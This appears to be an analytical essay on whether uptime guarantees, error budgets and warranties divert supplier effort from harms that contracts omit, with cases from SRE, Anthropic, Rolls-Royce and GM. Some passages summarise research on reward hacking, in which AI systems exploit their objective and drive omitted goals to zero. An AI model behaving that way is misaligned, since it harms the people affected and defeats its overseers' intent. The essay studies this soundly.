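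The contractor also has too little reason to improve quality that the contract doesn't specify, because it must persuade the buyer to pay for each improvement after developing it. Hart and colleagues assume that the contractor and buyer split the gain equally. A better way of handling distressed callers might cost £25,000 to develop and be worth £40,000 to the energy company. The contractor would expect to receive half of that, £20,000, so it wouldn't develop the improvement.

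In an earlier version of their model, Hart and colleagues made cost-cutting and quality improvement compete for the contractor's effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom. They dropped that assumption for simplicity and still found that the contractor cuts costs too far. Unwritten quality can therefore suffer even when *k* is zero. But the contractor would have the same reason to make those cuts without an uptime guarantee, so much of this harm is neglect. The guarantee causes diversion only if it changes which cuts are profitable. For example, a supplier that used to save money on spare servers may now owe credits if it does so, and may spend less on reviewers instead.

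Competition can correct the problem under fairly strict conditions. If consumers buy directly, can judge quality and can choose among competing suppliers at every level of quality, a supplier that lowers quality must accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues think buyers can judge the quality of most goods and plausibly of education, but probably not of health care. The energy company can tell when its agent is offline, but it will find manipulation harder to detect, and the householders who experience manipulation don't choose the agent's supplier.

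### The AI version of the argument

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this literature to AI. They treat the AI system, rather than the company, as the party working under an incomplete contract. That contract is its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. Designers leave things out of reward functions for many of the same reasons people leave them out of contracts. They can't foresee every situation, describing them all takes too much work, and no known technique can score some goals. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where a complete contract would need the right score for every pair of prompt and answer.

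Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a self-driving car as their multitask example. A designer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers. Strong rewards for arriving quickly may then make the car less likely to make room, so the designer may do better with weaker rewards.

They also explain where *s* comes from. A robot that earns points only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box will usually walk around the vase, because the law, the employer's opinion and the prospect of feeling guilty all add unwritten terms to the contract. An AI company is more like the person, because it can face lawsuits, lose customers and employ people who care about the harm. Its *s* is therefore rarely zero.

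*s* may still be low. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a language-model provider that supplies several competing firms. In this model, the provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or the whole market, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many developers probably see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than rare, uncertain liability. If so, they may already put so little effort into preventing some harms that a guarantee could divert little from them.

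*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the best-known formal result about omitted goals. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. If the system settles on a state that is best for its objective, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one could fall further, the system could use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

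Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four scores together. The squares of the scores can't sum to more than 100. If no score can go below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 for each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 each and let diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. A service that began with high diversity and well-being could easily have started with a higher total.

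Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like, but they need strong assumptions:

- Improving any attribute uses up shared resources, so some competition between goals is built in.
- Changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. In the recommendation example with a floor of zero, the total can't fall below zero.
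- The objective never changes, and the system pursues it to the limit.
- The system cares about nothing outside its objective, which amounts to setting *s* at zero.

The result depends on these assumptions. If the system must leave unchanged any attributes the objective omits, a suitable objective no longer produces harm. Outcomes can also keep improving if people regularly revise the objective to include what currently matters most, and the system doesn't waste resources or move too fast between revisions. Contracts for AI services change too, but revising them helps only if the new terms cover neglected harms. In June, Google Cloud lowered a target instead.

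Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of *reward hacking*, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. They also say it is unclear whether the harmful scenarios in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are easily avoidable. Their own theorems apply to systems capable enough to find extreme strategies. In one example, a superintelligent coding agent manages an energy grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing periodic simulation tests. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do serious damage, because it couldn't get its code accepted.

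Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an AI agent with a fixed budget of effort will generally put too little into any quality that its evaluation omits. Because they compare the agent with an ideal one rather than with the same agent under no evaluation, the theorem alone shows neglect of the omitted quality, not that evaluation diverts effort from it. Raising the reward for a measured quality does divert effort in their model, but only because the budget can't grow.

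Wang and Huang also give a reason to expect failure definitions to cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong as agents gain tools. Each tool adds something to get right, and so does each pair of tools that interact. The energy company's agent might look up an address correctly and send a message correctly, yet do harm by sending that address to an abusive former partner. If every pair interacts, an agent with five tools has at least 15 things to get right, and an agent with 20 tools has at least 210. A testing budget that grew only fourfold, in line with the number of tools, would fall far behind.

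These results about AI systems are relevant to guarantees when a supplier trains or selects its model using the contract's measure. The failure definition can then affect the model's behaviour as well as how engineers spend their time. If the supplier only reports its error rate to the customer and trains the model on something broader, the definition does not affect the model's behaviour in this way.

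### Reasons to expect little diversion

Many guarantees carry small penalties. If *k* is 0.5 and credits raise *b* only from 0.50 to 0.51, effort on uncovered harms falls by just 2%. Insurance can further weaken the incentive to prevent covered errors. If the insured supplier in the earlier example had fixed five of March's 18 errors beforehand, the insurer would have saved £5,000, but the supplier would have saved nothing, at least until its next premium.

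This is a good objection to the claim that guarantees divert much effort, but it applies equally to the claim that they improve uptime. In the model both changes come from the same rise in *b*, so a credit too small to move anyone away from work on manipulation won't move many people to work on outages. A seller can't sensibly argue that its credits strongly encourage reliability but are too small to distort anything, unless it also has reason to think that *k* is near zero or negative.

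The size of the credit may also understate the incentive, because a supplier that misses a target can lose a renewal or be embarrassed in front of other buyers. The incentive also depends on how close the supplier is to the trigger. A service that comfortably exceeds its uptime target gains little from another engineer, while one just below the target may gain a great deal. The constant *b* in the formulas is an average, so it doesn't show this variation.

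Another objection is that people do good work without payment for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom agree, and assume that workers enjoy some amount of effort and that teachers will teach higher-level thinking without a bonus. In the model, though, conscience raises *s*, which increases the supplier's work on uncovered harms but doesn't change how much of that work the guarantee displaces. If *s* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.5, raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts *e*₂ from 0.87 to 0.67. This loss of 0.20 is the same as when *s* was 0.5, although it is a smaller share of the total. Conscience would prevent diversion if staff refused to give up work on serious harms whatever else the company needed, which is possible but requires more than staff caring about those harms.

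Repeated dealings offer a better defence, because a customer can decline to renew with a supplier whose agent treats people badly, even if the contract never mentions such treatment. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study how such informal judgements combine with formal measures. The two are often substitutes. If the formal measure is nearly perfect, a firm loses little by breaking its informal promises, so nobody can rely on them. But a better formal measure can also make the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more reason to keep those promises.

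A guarantee could therefore change *s* as well as *b*. With *k* at 0.5, a rise in *b* of 0.3 causes no diversion if *s* also rises by 0.15. The same rise causes more diversion if the customer starts treating the uptime report as a full account of the supplier's performance and stops asking about anything else. Repeated dealings also discourage only the harms that the customer eventually learns about and minds, which again excludes many harms to householders.

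### Predictions that evidence could refute

The theory makes specific predictions, but it doesn't predict that every narrow guarantee draws effort away from other harms. A researcher could test some of its predictions by comparing similar suppliers with and without a guarantee.

1. **Covered effort rises with the payment at stake.** If suppliers with large penalties work no harder on uptime or accuracy than suppliers with none, the guarantee is probably too weak to divert effort either.
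2. **Diversion depends on resources.** Work on uncovered harms should fall most where staff and release dates are fixed, and least where the supplier can hire. Equal falls in both settings would suggest that competition for resources isn't the cause.
3. **Shared tools produce spillover.** Harms that reviewers can spot while checking for covered failures should decline after a guarantee. Harms that need separate tests should not. If both decline equally, something else is probably improving the product.
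4. **Suppliers that did no work on a harm have none to divert.** If such suppliers do no worse on that harm after signing than similar suppliers without a guarantee, that is no evidence against the theory. Diversion should appear among suppliers that would otherwise have done some work.
5. **The effect is strongest near the trigger.** A supplier slightly short of its target should move more people than one that easily meets it. If distance from the target makes no difference, the contract payment is unlikely to be what moves them.
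6. **Suppliers fix errors that are cheap to fix before errors that do more harm.** This should happen where the failure definition counts them equally. If suppliers instead fix the dangerous errors first, reputation, conscience or law must matter more than the count.
7. **Uncovered harms to outsiders suffer more than uncovered harms to customers.** Customers can complain, switch suppliers or refuse a distorting guarantee. If harms to householders hold up just as well as harms to the energy company, then something outside the contract is protecting them.

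## Do uptime targets and error budgets displace other reliability work?

Software companies have long run their services against numerical targets, and some have written rules about what work engineers must stop when a service misses one. This makes *site reliability engineering* (SRE), the practice of keeping large online services working, a good place to look for the effects that the multitask model predicts. Many of the targets are internal, with no customer to compensate, so the evidence bears on contracts only indirectly. However, companies usually turn an uptime guarantee into one of these targets for their engineers.

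### From indicator to error budget

SRE begins with a *service level indicator* (SLI), a measurement such as the share of requests that succeed. The SLO sets a target for that measurement over a period, for example 99.9% over four weeks. The *error budget* is the amount of failure the target permits, in this case 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them. If the budget is measured in time, the service can be down for about 40 of the 40,320 minutes in that period. A target of 99.99% would allow about four minutes, which is barely enough time for an engineer to notice a problem.

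An SLO stricter than the SLA warns engineers before the company breaches its contract. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, suggest, for example, an SLO of 99.95% and an SLA of 99.9%. Over 28 days, the engineers would use up their error budget after 20 minutes of downtime and have another 20 minutes before the company owed anyone money.

A team with error budget left can use it for riskier releases. Google doesn't want some services to do much better than their targets. Its Chubby service, which helps other systems coordinate, failed so rarely that other teams built products that couldn't work without it. Google now deliberately takes Chubby offline in any quarter when real failures haven't lowered its uptime to the target. For a team like Chubby's, the target should draw the most effort away from other work when uptime is close to it, as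 the theory predicts.

### What stops when the budget runs out

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's sample policy for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its service-level objective (SLO), except for security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, the highest class of bug, for which everyone drops other work.

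The engineers must also switch to reliability work if their own code or a mistake in procedure used up the budget. They may go on building features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, or if the errors came from users outside the target's scope, such as people running load tests. Even if the budget has not run out, when a single incident uses more than 20% of it (200 failed requests in the example above), the team must write a postmortem (an analysis of what went wrong) and take at least one top-priority step to address the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

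The policy deliberately moves effort to reliability when the data shows a need. Thurgood presents it as permission to make that shift and says it "is not intended to serve as a punishment for missing SLOs". By Thurgood's estimate, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, and feature work competes with stability work. Thurgood calls the error budget a "control mechanism for diverting attention to stability as needed". In the multitask model's terms, the policy rests on the assumption that *k* is positive between uptime and new features.

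*Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) gives the example of a team that normally spends 95% of each two-week work period on features and 5% on reliability, but might agree to split its time equally while the service is missing its SLO. For ten engineers, that raises reliability work from five working days per period to 50. This isn't diversion if the extra 45 days would all have gone to new features. But a policy with only two categories of work counts everything it doesn't class as reliability under "features". If the supplier of the energy company's agent has an engineer improving replies to despairing householders, that engineer's time probably falls in the 95%.

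A freeze can also delay such an improvement after the engineer has finished it. Suppose the new replies are ready on the day an outage uses up the budget. If the budget covers a rolling four-week window, the service could stay over budget until that day drops out, and the replies would wait four weeks unless someone classed the problem as P0. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that such a long freeze may be unacceptable in practice and treat freezes as a last resort. They suggest other responses, including paying for spare capacity, which uses money instead of engineers' time. They also describe a "silver bullet", a rarely used right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze.

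It is unclear how many teams enforce such policies. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 professionals, of whom 46% used SLOs, but the survey "did not explore error-budget usage". The nearest figure is that 90% of those with SLOs take some action after missing a target. The most common response, at 73%, was non-disciplinary internal action, which could mean anything from a freeze to a meeting. Hidalgo, who wrote a book on SLOs, considers the choice between shipping features and freezing them too limited for real companies, where sometimes one team member needs to change plans and sometimes the whole company does for a quarter. If most teams use their budgets this loosely, error budgets displace less other work than the written policies suggest, and probably improve uptime less too.

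### Wrong answers that leave the budget untouched

Two hypothetical AI services each handle a million requests in four weeks. Service A sometimes returns an error, but its other replies are correct. Service B always replies, but 1% of its replies are fluent and wrong. Both have a 99.9% availability target and no target for correctness.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that return an error | 1,500 | 0 |
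| Fluent wrong answers | 0 | 10,000 |
| Share of availability budget spent | 150% | 0% |
| Share of a 99.9% correctness budget, if there were one | 0% | 1,000% |
| Result under Google's example policy | Releases stop | Releases continue |

Service B would have used up a four-week correctness budget before the end of the third day, yet service A's engineers are the ones who have to stop releasing. Scott (2021), in *Avoiding the 'SLOs as Reliability Theater' trap*, describes the same weakness in ordinary software. If a team measures users' happiness by the share of requests that return a success code, incorrect data returned with a success code raises no alert. Scott, an engineer at the payments company Stripe, uses the term *surrogation* for attending to a measure instead of the thing it stands for.

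An availability target can even penalise a fix. Suppose service B's engineers build a check that catches every wrong answer and returns an error instead. Users are safer, but the service now fails 10,000 requests, ten times its availability budget, so releases stop. The team could avoid this by returning refusals with a success code, but then the refusals wouldn't count as failures either.

A target can fail to measure a harm without diverting work from preventing it. Neither the survey nor Google's published work on availability metrics compares the correctness work of similar teams with and without an availability SLO.

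### How measures steer engineers

In *Nines are Not Enough* (2019), Mogul and Wilkes, who both work at Google, explain why the measures tend to stay narrow. They write that most commercial SLAs concern availability because better promises are "insanely hard to specify". Customers want different things and can rarely describe them in measurable terms. Every extra SLO also costs money to measure, and customers don't like long lists of them. When a provider can't afford to measure everything, Mogul and Wilkes suggest keeping the SLOs whose consequences matter most.

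That advice could divert money from other monitoring, because a provider that pays to check its contractual promises may have less left to monitor anything else. But Mogul and Wilkes are proposing a method and don't report what companies gave up.

They also give reasons to expect providers to do more than the contract requires. An outage on Black Friday hurts a retailer far more than one of the same length in March, but a simple uptime promise counts the two equally. Cloud providers nevertheless aim for better service on important dates because they want to keep their customers. Providers also set internal targets for properties too hard or risky to promise in a contract. In the multitask model, these are cases where *s* is well above zero.

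There is better evidence that changing how reliability is measured changes which faults engineers pursue. In *Meaningful Availability* (2020), Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues studied Google's office software, including Gmail and Drive. Its SLA had a 5% error threshold, like Google Cloud's Gemini agreement, so an error rate of 5.1% counted the same as one of 99%.

Counting the share of successful requests avoids that threshold but gives heavy users too much weight. In one large group, the busiest 1% of users generated 62% of the activity. At a customer with more than 100,000 users, a few people had connected an outside application that kept retrying failed requests, which made Gmail look less reliable than it was for everyone else there.

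Hauer and colleagues replaced this count with *user-uptime*. The time after a successful request counts as up until that user's next request, and the time after a failed one counts as down. For Gmail, a gap of more than 30 minutes counts as neither, because the user has probably gone away. The total gives users' time equal weight, however many requests they send. A second step finds the worst minute, the worst hour and so on, up to the worst month. Drive and Hangouts, Google's messaging service, had equal availability over one month, but the new measure showed that Hangouts had one bad episode of about four hours, while Drive had many short ones.

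Google's teams used these results to find and fix short outages that monthly averages had hidden. This supports the claim that covered failures get more attention, although the evidence is the company's own account and has no comparison group. Hauer and colleagues don't report what the engineers would otherwise have done with the time. Their measure is also calculated from each request's recorded success or failure, so a fluent wrong answer would still count as uptime.

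Staff can also respond to a target by changing what they record. Many companies track the average time their engineers take to restore a service. Depierre (2021), in *Seeing like an SRE*, writes from experience that once managers base decisions on this average, teams are likely to change what they count as an incident and when they say it starts and ends. The average can then improve even if work on covered and uncovered harms stays the same. A researcher who relied on a supplier's own uptime record could mistake that improvement for extra effort.

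### Processors that compute wrong results

Computers can also give wrong results without reporting a fault. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes small manufacturing defects that make some processor cores, the parts of a chip that execute instructions, occasionally miscalculate. Google found a few of these "mercurial" cores in every several thousand machines, and factory tests had missed them. A wrong computation is often the only symptom, and small changes to code can make a core much more or less reliable (Hochschild and colleagues, quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2021).

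Engineers call this problem *silent data corruption*. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case where it left rows missing from a database, and says such faults can take months to debug. Mogul and Wilkes note that a customer may not discover for years or decades that stored data has been lost.

If a system returns a corrupted result with a success code, the error doesn't count against its availability budget. Google and Facebook still traced such errors to particular processors, and Facebook published methods for detecting them. So a harm that an availability measure misses can get serious engineering effort, at least when it threatens the company's own data. The case gives less reason to expect that effort for harms to outsiders. It also doesn't rule out that uptime targets diverted effort, because the companies might have found the faults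 sooner if their engineers had spent less time on uptime.

### Degraded answers at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got noticeably worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the trouble to three overlapping bugs:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made it worse on 29 August, and two days later it reached a peak of 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.
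- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Dropped words.** Another change on 25 August exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. To save time, Claude's software used an approximate method to find the likeliest next tokens, and the fault sometimes made it drop the likeliest one. Anthropic reversed this change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

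The service was still answering these requests, so an SLA based on server errors would not have counted the bad answers as failures. A correctness target could have made the problem obvious. If every misrouted request had counted as a failure, a rate of 0.8% would have used up the 28-day error budget for a 99.9% target in three and a half days, by about 8 August. At 16%, the same budget would have lasted about four hours. These figures overstate the harm, because some misrouted requests may have got good answers. Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, according to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

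Such a target would have needed better tests than Anthropic had. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. The company also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. If Anthropic had based a correctness SLO on those evaluations, the service would probably have met it throughout the decline.

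Anthropic had also been struggling to keep its service running. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, on capacity and reliability problems "throughout much of July and August". Neither his comment nor the postmortem mentions an uptime target, a contract or any transfer of staff. Engineers may have been too busy with those problems to check the quality of answers, but the problem Anthropic documented was that it failed to detect the drop in quality.

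Uptime work could also have helped with these bugs. Two of them arrived with changes to software or configuration, and a further change made the misrouting much worse. Teams that release changes gradually to avoid outages could also limit this kind of damage, which would be spillover. A freeze on changes in late August might have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic's remedies were more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service, and an exact method for choosing tokens, for which it accepted a small loss of efficiency.

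Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026, when three changes made its programming tool worse. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long delays were making the screen appear frozen for some users. A change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered code quality. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

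Again, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. Its tests of the instruction to be brief showed no decline over several weeks, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. According to InfoQ (2026), many staff were also using different versions of the tool from the public. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away.

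The March decision comes closer to diversion than anything in 2025, because Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality for speed. More reasoning generally improves an answer but takes longer, so *k* can be positive here even if no engineer changes jobs. But Anthropic was responding to users' complaints, and mentions no speed target or contract. It reversed the decision after about five weeks because of further complaints. A supplier that owed credits for slow replies would have more reason to make the same trade and less reason to undo it, though this would depend largely on how the contract measured speed. Google Cloud's speed guarantee ignores thinking time, so cutting the reasoning short would not help the company meet it.

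### Targets for correctness and freshness

Defenders of SLOs can fairly reply that a team can choose a better indicator. Scott notes that if data is incorrect, the team can update its measure to take correctness into account. It can do the same for freshness, for example by tracking the share of tariff answers that draw on a price list less than a day old.

Such a target needn't require much checking. Suppose the supplier of the energy company's agent sets a correctness target of 99.9%, has people check 500 random answers a month, and investigates whenever they find two or more errors. If 1% of answers are wrong, this rule will prompt an investigation in about 24 months out of 25. If the agent is exactly on target, the rule will raise a false alarm in about one month out of 11. The supplier can therefore detect the fault in service B, as long as the checkers can recognise a wrong answer.

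An internal target is also easier to revise than a negotiated contract, because the supplier doesn't need the customer's consent. McCoy and Forsgren recommend reviewing new SLOs every one to three months and established ones every six to twelve. In the survey, however, 54% of companies with SLOs did not review them regularly, and only 12% said that overspending an error budget prompted a review. The choice of indicators was also narrow, with 87% using availability and 20% using durability, the chance that a service keeps its data. The survey report gives no figure for correctness.

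Difficulty explains some of this. In *The Map Is Not the Territory*, Desai (2019) warned that the simplifying assumptions behind SLOs can lead to bad decisions about complex services. Desai, who is responsible for the reliability of Google Cloud's data analytics products, calls correctness "a fiendishly hard problem" in *Rethinking SLOs*, an interview published by Google. A storage system can use short codes called checksums to detect whether data has changed, but an analytics service often has no independent record of the right answer. Desai's team had worked mainly on errors and performance, which Desai considered the most productive place to start because slowdowns often come before outages. Easily measured work came first here, but Desai doesn't attribute that to a contract or a target.

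Adding targets also creates problems. Desai mentions an internal Google service with about a quarter of a million SLOs. A service with that many always misses some of them, and even with a few hundred, alerting an engineer to every miss would be unbearable. Desai says this gives teams reasonable incentives to loosen their targets. A new correctness SLO could easily become another alert that engineers ignore.

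Even a target that engineers take seriously covers only what its indicator measures. McCoy and Forsgren point out that an application that reports on the quality of its own responses may not detect that they are bad. Human checkers can catch more, but mainly the kinds of error they are instructed to look for.

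## What do warranty costs lead manufacturers to fix and to leave alone?

A manufacturer that sells a faulty car under warranty has to pay for the repair, while a software team that misses an internal target usually owes nobody any money. The manufacturer also keeps a record of what each fault costs. Those costs give it a reason to fix some faults and a way to decide that others aren't worth fixing.

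Economists have several explanations for why manufacturers offer warranties. Michael Spence and Sanford Grossman treated them as signals of quality. A generous warranty costs less to the maker of a reliable product, so buyers who can't judge the product directly can judge it by its warranty. A warranty also insures buyers who would struggle with a large repair bill, and it gives the maker a financial reason to prevent failures. The legal scholar George Priest argued that warranties assign each loss to whichever side can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply, which would explain why they often exclude misuse. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross added that buyer and maker both affect how long a product lasts, and neither can watch the other closely. A partial warranty is a compromise that leaves buyers some reason to take care and makers some reason to build well. *Signaling New Product Reliability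 with After-Sales Service Contracts* (Bakshi, Kim and Savva, 2015) applies the signalling idea to maintenance contracts.

If warranties work as incentives, products should fail less often when the maker bears more of the cost of failure. Aircraft engines are a good test of this.

### Engines paid for by the flying hour

Airlines can pay for engine maintenance in two ways. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so the engine maker can earn more when its engines break down. Under a performance-based contract, which Rolls-Royce sells as "Power by the Hour", the airline pays a fee for each hour it flies and the maker bears the cost of repairs.

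People in the industry disagreed about whether this made engines better. *Services in Manufacturing Industries* (Guajardo Andrades, 2012) cites a 2008 survey in which 33% of respondents had evidence of higher performance or lower cost from such contracts, 36% had none, and 31% thought it was too early to tell. Engines might not improve because a supplier could keep aircraft flying by stocking more spare parts instead of making engines more reliable, which is the multitask problem again. An airline that no longer pays for repairs might also treat its engines more roughly.

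In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2012) used Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007 to test whether these contracts affect engine reliability. Their main sample had 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had each had at least one unplanned removal from an aircraft. About 79% were under performance-based contracts. They measured reliability by flying hours per unplanned removal.

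The raw averages differ only slightly, at 6,575 hours under performance-based contracts and 6,016 under time-and-materials contracts. After controlling for engine age, flight length and the customer's fleet, the researchers used an ordinary regression to estimate the benefit of performance-based contracts at 30 hours, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

But customers choose their contracts, and a customer that works its engines hard has the most to gain from a fixed hourly fee. Suppose engines under light use run 7,000 hours between failures, engines under heavy use run 5,000, and the performance-based contract adds 2,000 hours to either. If all the heavy users choose that contract and all the light users choose time and materials, both groups will average 7,000 hours and the contract will seem to have no effect.

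To correct for this, the researchers used a two-stage model. They first estimated how likely each engine was to be under a performance-based contract, given the customer's fleet and region and how long the engine model had been on the market. They then used that estimate to adjust the reliability comparison. The estimated benefit rose from 30 hours to 2,525 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 882 to 4,168. Across their checks, engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under performance-based contracts.

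More frequent planned maintenance explains part of the gain. Engines under performance-based contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals over the five years, compared with 0.35 for the others. When the model leaves out planned removals, the estimated benefit is 2,968 hours, so the extra maintenance accounts for roughly 15% of it. Guajardo and colleagues think the rest could come from better work at each visit, such as replacing parts before they fail.

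This is better evidence than anything from software that having to pay for a defined failure leads a supplier to prevent it. But the result depends almost entirely on the correction. No factor in the model affects the choice of contract without also affecting reliability, so the model relies on an assumption about how unobserved differences between customers are distributed. Guajardo and colleagues estimated the gain at 10% to 25% in a 2009 draft, which suggests that its size depends on modelling choices. The main sample also leaves out engines that never failed unexpectedly. In the wider set of 763 engines, 40% had an unplanned removal under each type of contract.

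The improvement is also measured against a contract that rewards the supplier for breakdowns, so some of it may come from removing that reward. A supplier that already charges a flat monthly fee for an AI system has no such reward.

The study gives no direct evidence on whether suppliers divert effort from harms their contracts don't cover. Rolls-Royce's data did not include spare parts or repair speed, so nobody can tell whether either got worse. A shift away from safety seems unlikely here, though, because preventing the engine failures that cost the supplier money also reduces the worst uncovered harm, danger to passengers. An uptime guarantee for an AI agent would do much less to reduce uncovered harms, because dangerous advice doesn't count as downtime.

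### What buyers pay for a longer car warranty

Guajardo Andrades measured how buyers respond to ordinary car warranties, but not how reliable the cars become. Buyers in the United States would typically pay about $850 for an extra year of warranty, or 2.5% of the average car price. For an average car, a 9% longer warranty raised demand about as much as a 3% improvement in quality or a 1% price cut.

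A longer warranty also raised sales more for lower-quality cars. This looks more like insurance than signalling, since people value cover most on cars they expect to need repairs. The maker of a mediocre car can therefore win customers either by improving the car or by promising to repair it for longer. The longer promise brings more repair bills, which should push the maker to improve the engineering, but only for faults that lead to claims, and some dangerous faults lead to very few.

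### The ignition switch

In February and March 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled 2.6 million small cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash.

The fullest official account is a statement of facts that GM admitted in an agreement with prosecutors, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key out of "Run". The supplier, Delphi, repeatedly measured less in tests in 2001 and early 2002. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the part, approved it anyway. He was "tired of the switch from hell" and didn't want to delay production. GM launched the Saturn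 Ion with this switch in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

Complaints began almost immediately. GM opened an inquiry into possible changes to new cars in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 without making any. The engineers had decided that the fault was not a safety problem. They rejected each proposed fix as too slow, too expensive and only partly effective, and concluded that none was "an acceptable business case". The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance disagreed, arguing that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that GM should fix it whatever the cost.

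Meanwhile GM had warned its dealers, but not its customers, that the cars could stall. It told dealers to advise drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate the delay. According to his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), engineers listed two possible "Best Solutions" for a review committee in March 2005, and neither would have improved the switch itself.

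A second inquiry began in May 2005, when a manager noted that GM was having to buy Cobalts back from customers. This time the engineers agreed to replace the slot in the head of the key with a hole, so that a hanging key ring would exert less leverage. The change would have significantly reduced the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car, but GM dropped it too.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, so investigators couldn't tell the two switches apart without opening them. Nobody replaced the switches in cars already on the road. Dealers could offer customers who complained an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole, but only about 430 people received one before the recall.

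GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the front airbags from inflating. Its compensation fund used a broader test and eventually accepted 124 death claims. The fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, explained the test in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). Pedestrians and people in other vehicles could qualify, and a driver's negligence didn't count against a claim. GM set no limit on the total it would pay.

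### Ninety cents a car

A GM email, excerpted in AllAboutLean's *Excerpt from GM Email on the GM Recalls* (2014), compared the cost of a new ignition switch with what it would save in warranty repairs. The new switch would cost about $0.90 more per car and need $400,000 of tooling for a volume of almost 500,000. The "warranty offset", or expected saving on claims, was $0.10 to $0.15 per car.

The email is probably exhibit 28 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Document Binder Index* (2014). The index lists it as an email chain of 30 September 2005 from Steven Kirkman to DeGiorgio, with the subject "No new Delta/Kappa ign switch for MY 08" (model year 2008). Delta was GM's name for the car family that included the Ion and the Cobalt. The subject fits, but the index doesn't reproduce the message.

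For 500,000 cars, the figures work out as follows.

| | Per car | 500,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer switch | $0.90 | $450,000 |
| Tooling | $0.80 | $400,000 |
| Total cost | $1.70 | $850,000 |
| Warranty saving | $0.10 to $0.15 | $50,000 to $75,000 |
| Net cost to GM | $1.55 to $1.60 | $775,000 to $800,000 |

Selling more cars would not have made the new switch worth its cost, because even with the tooling already paid for, each one would have cost 90 cents more and saved at most 15 cents in warranty costs.

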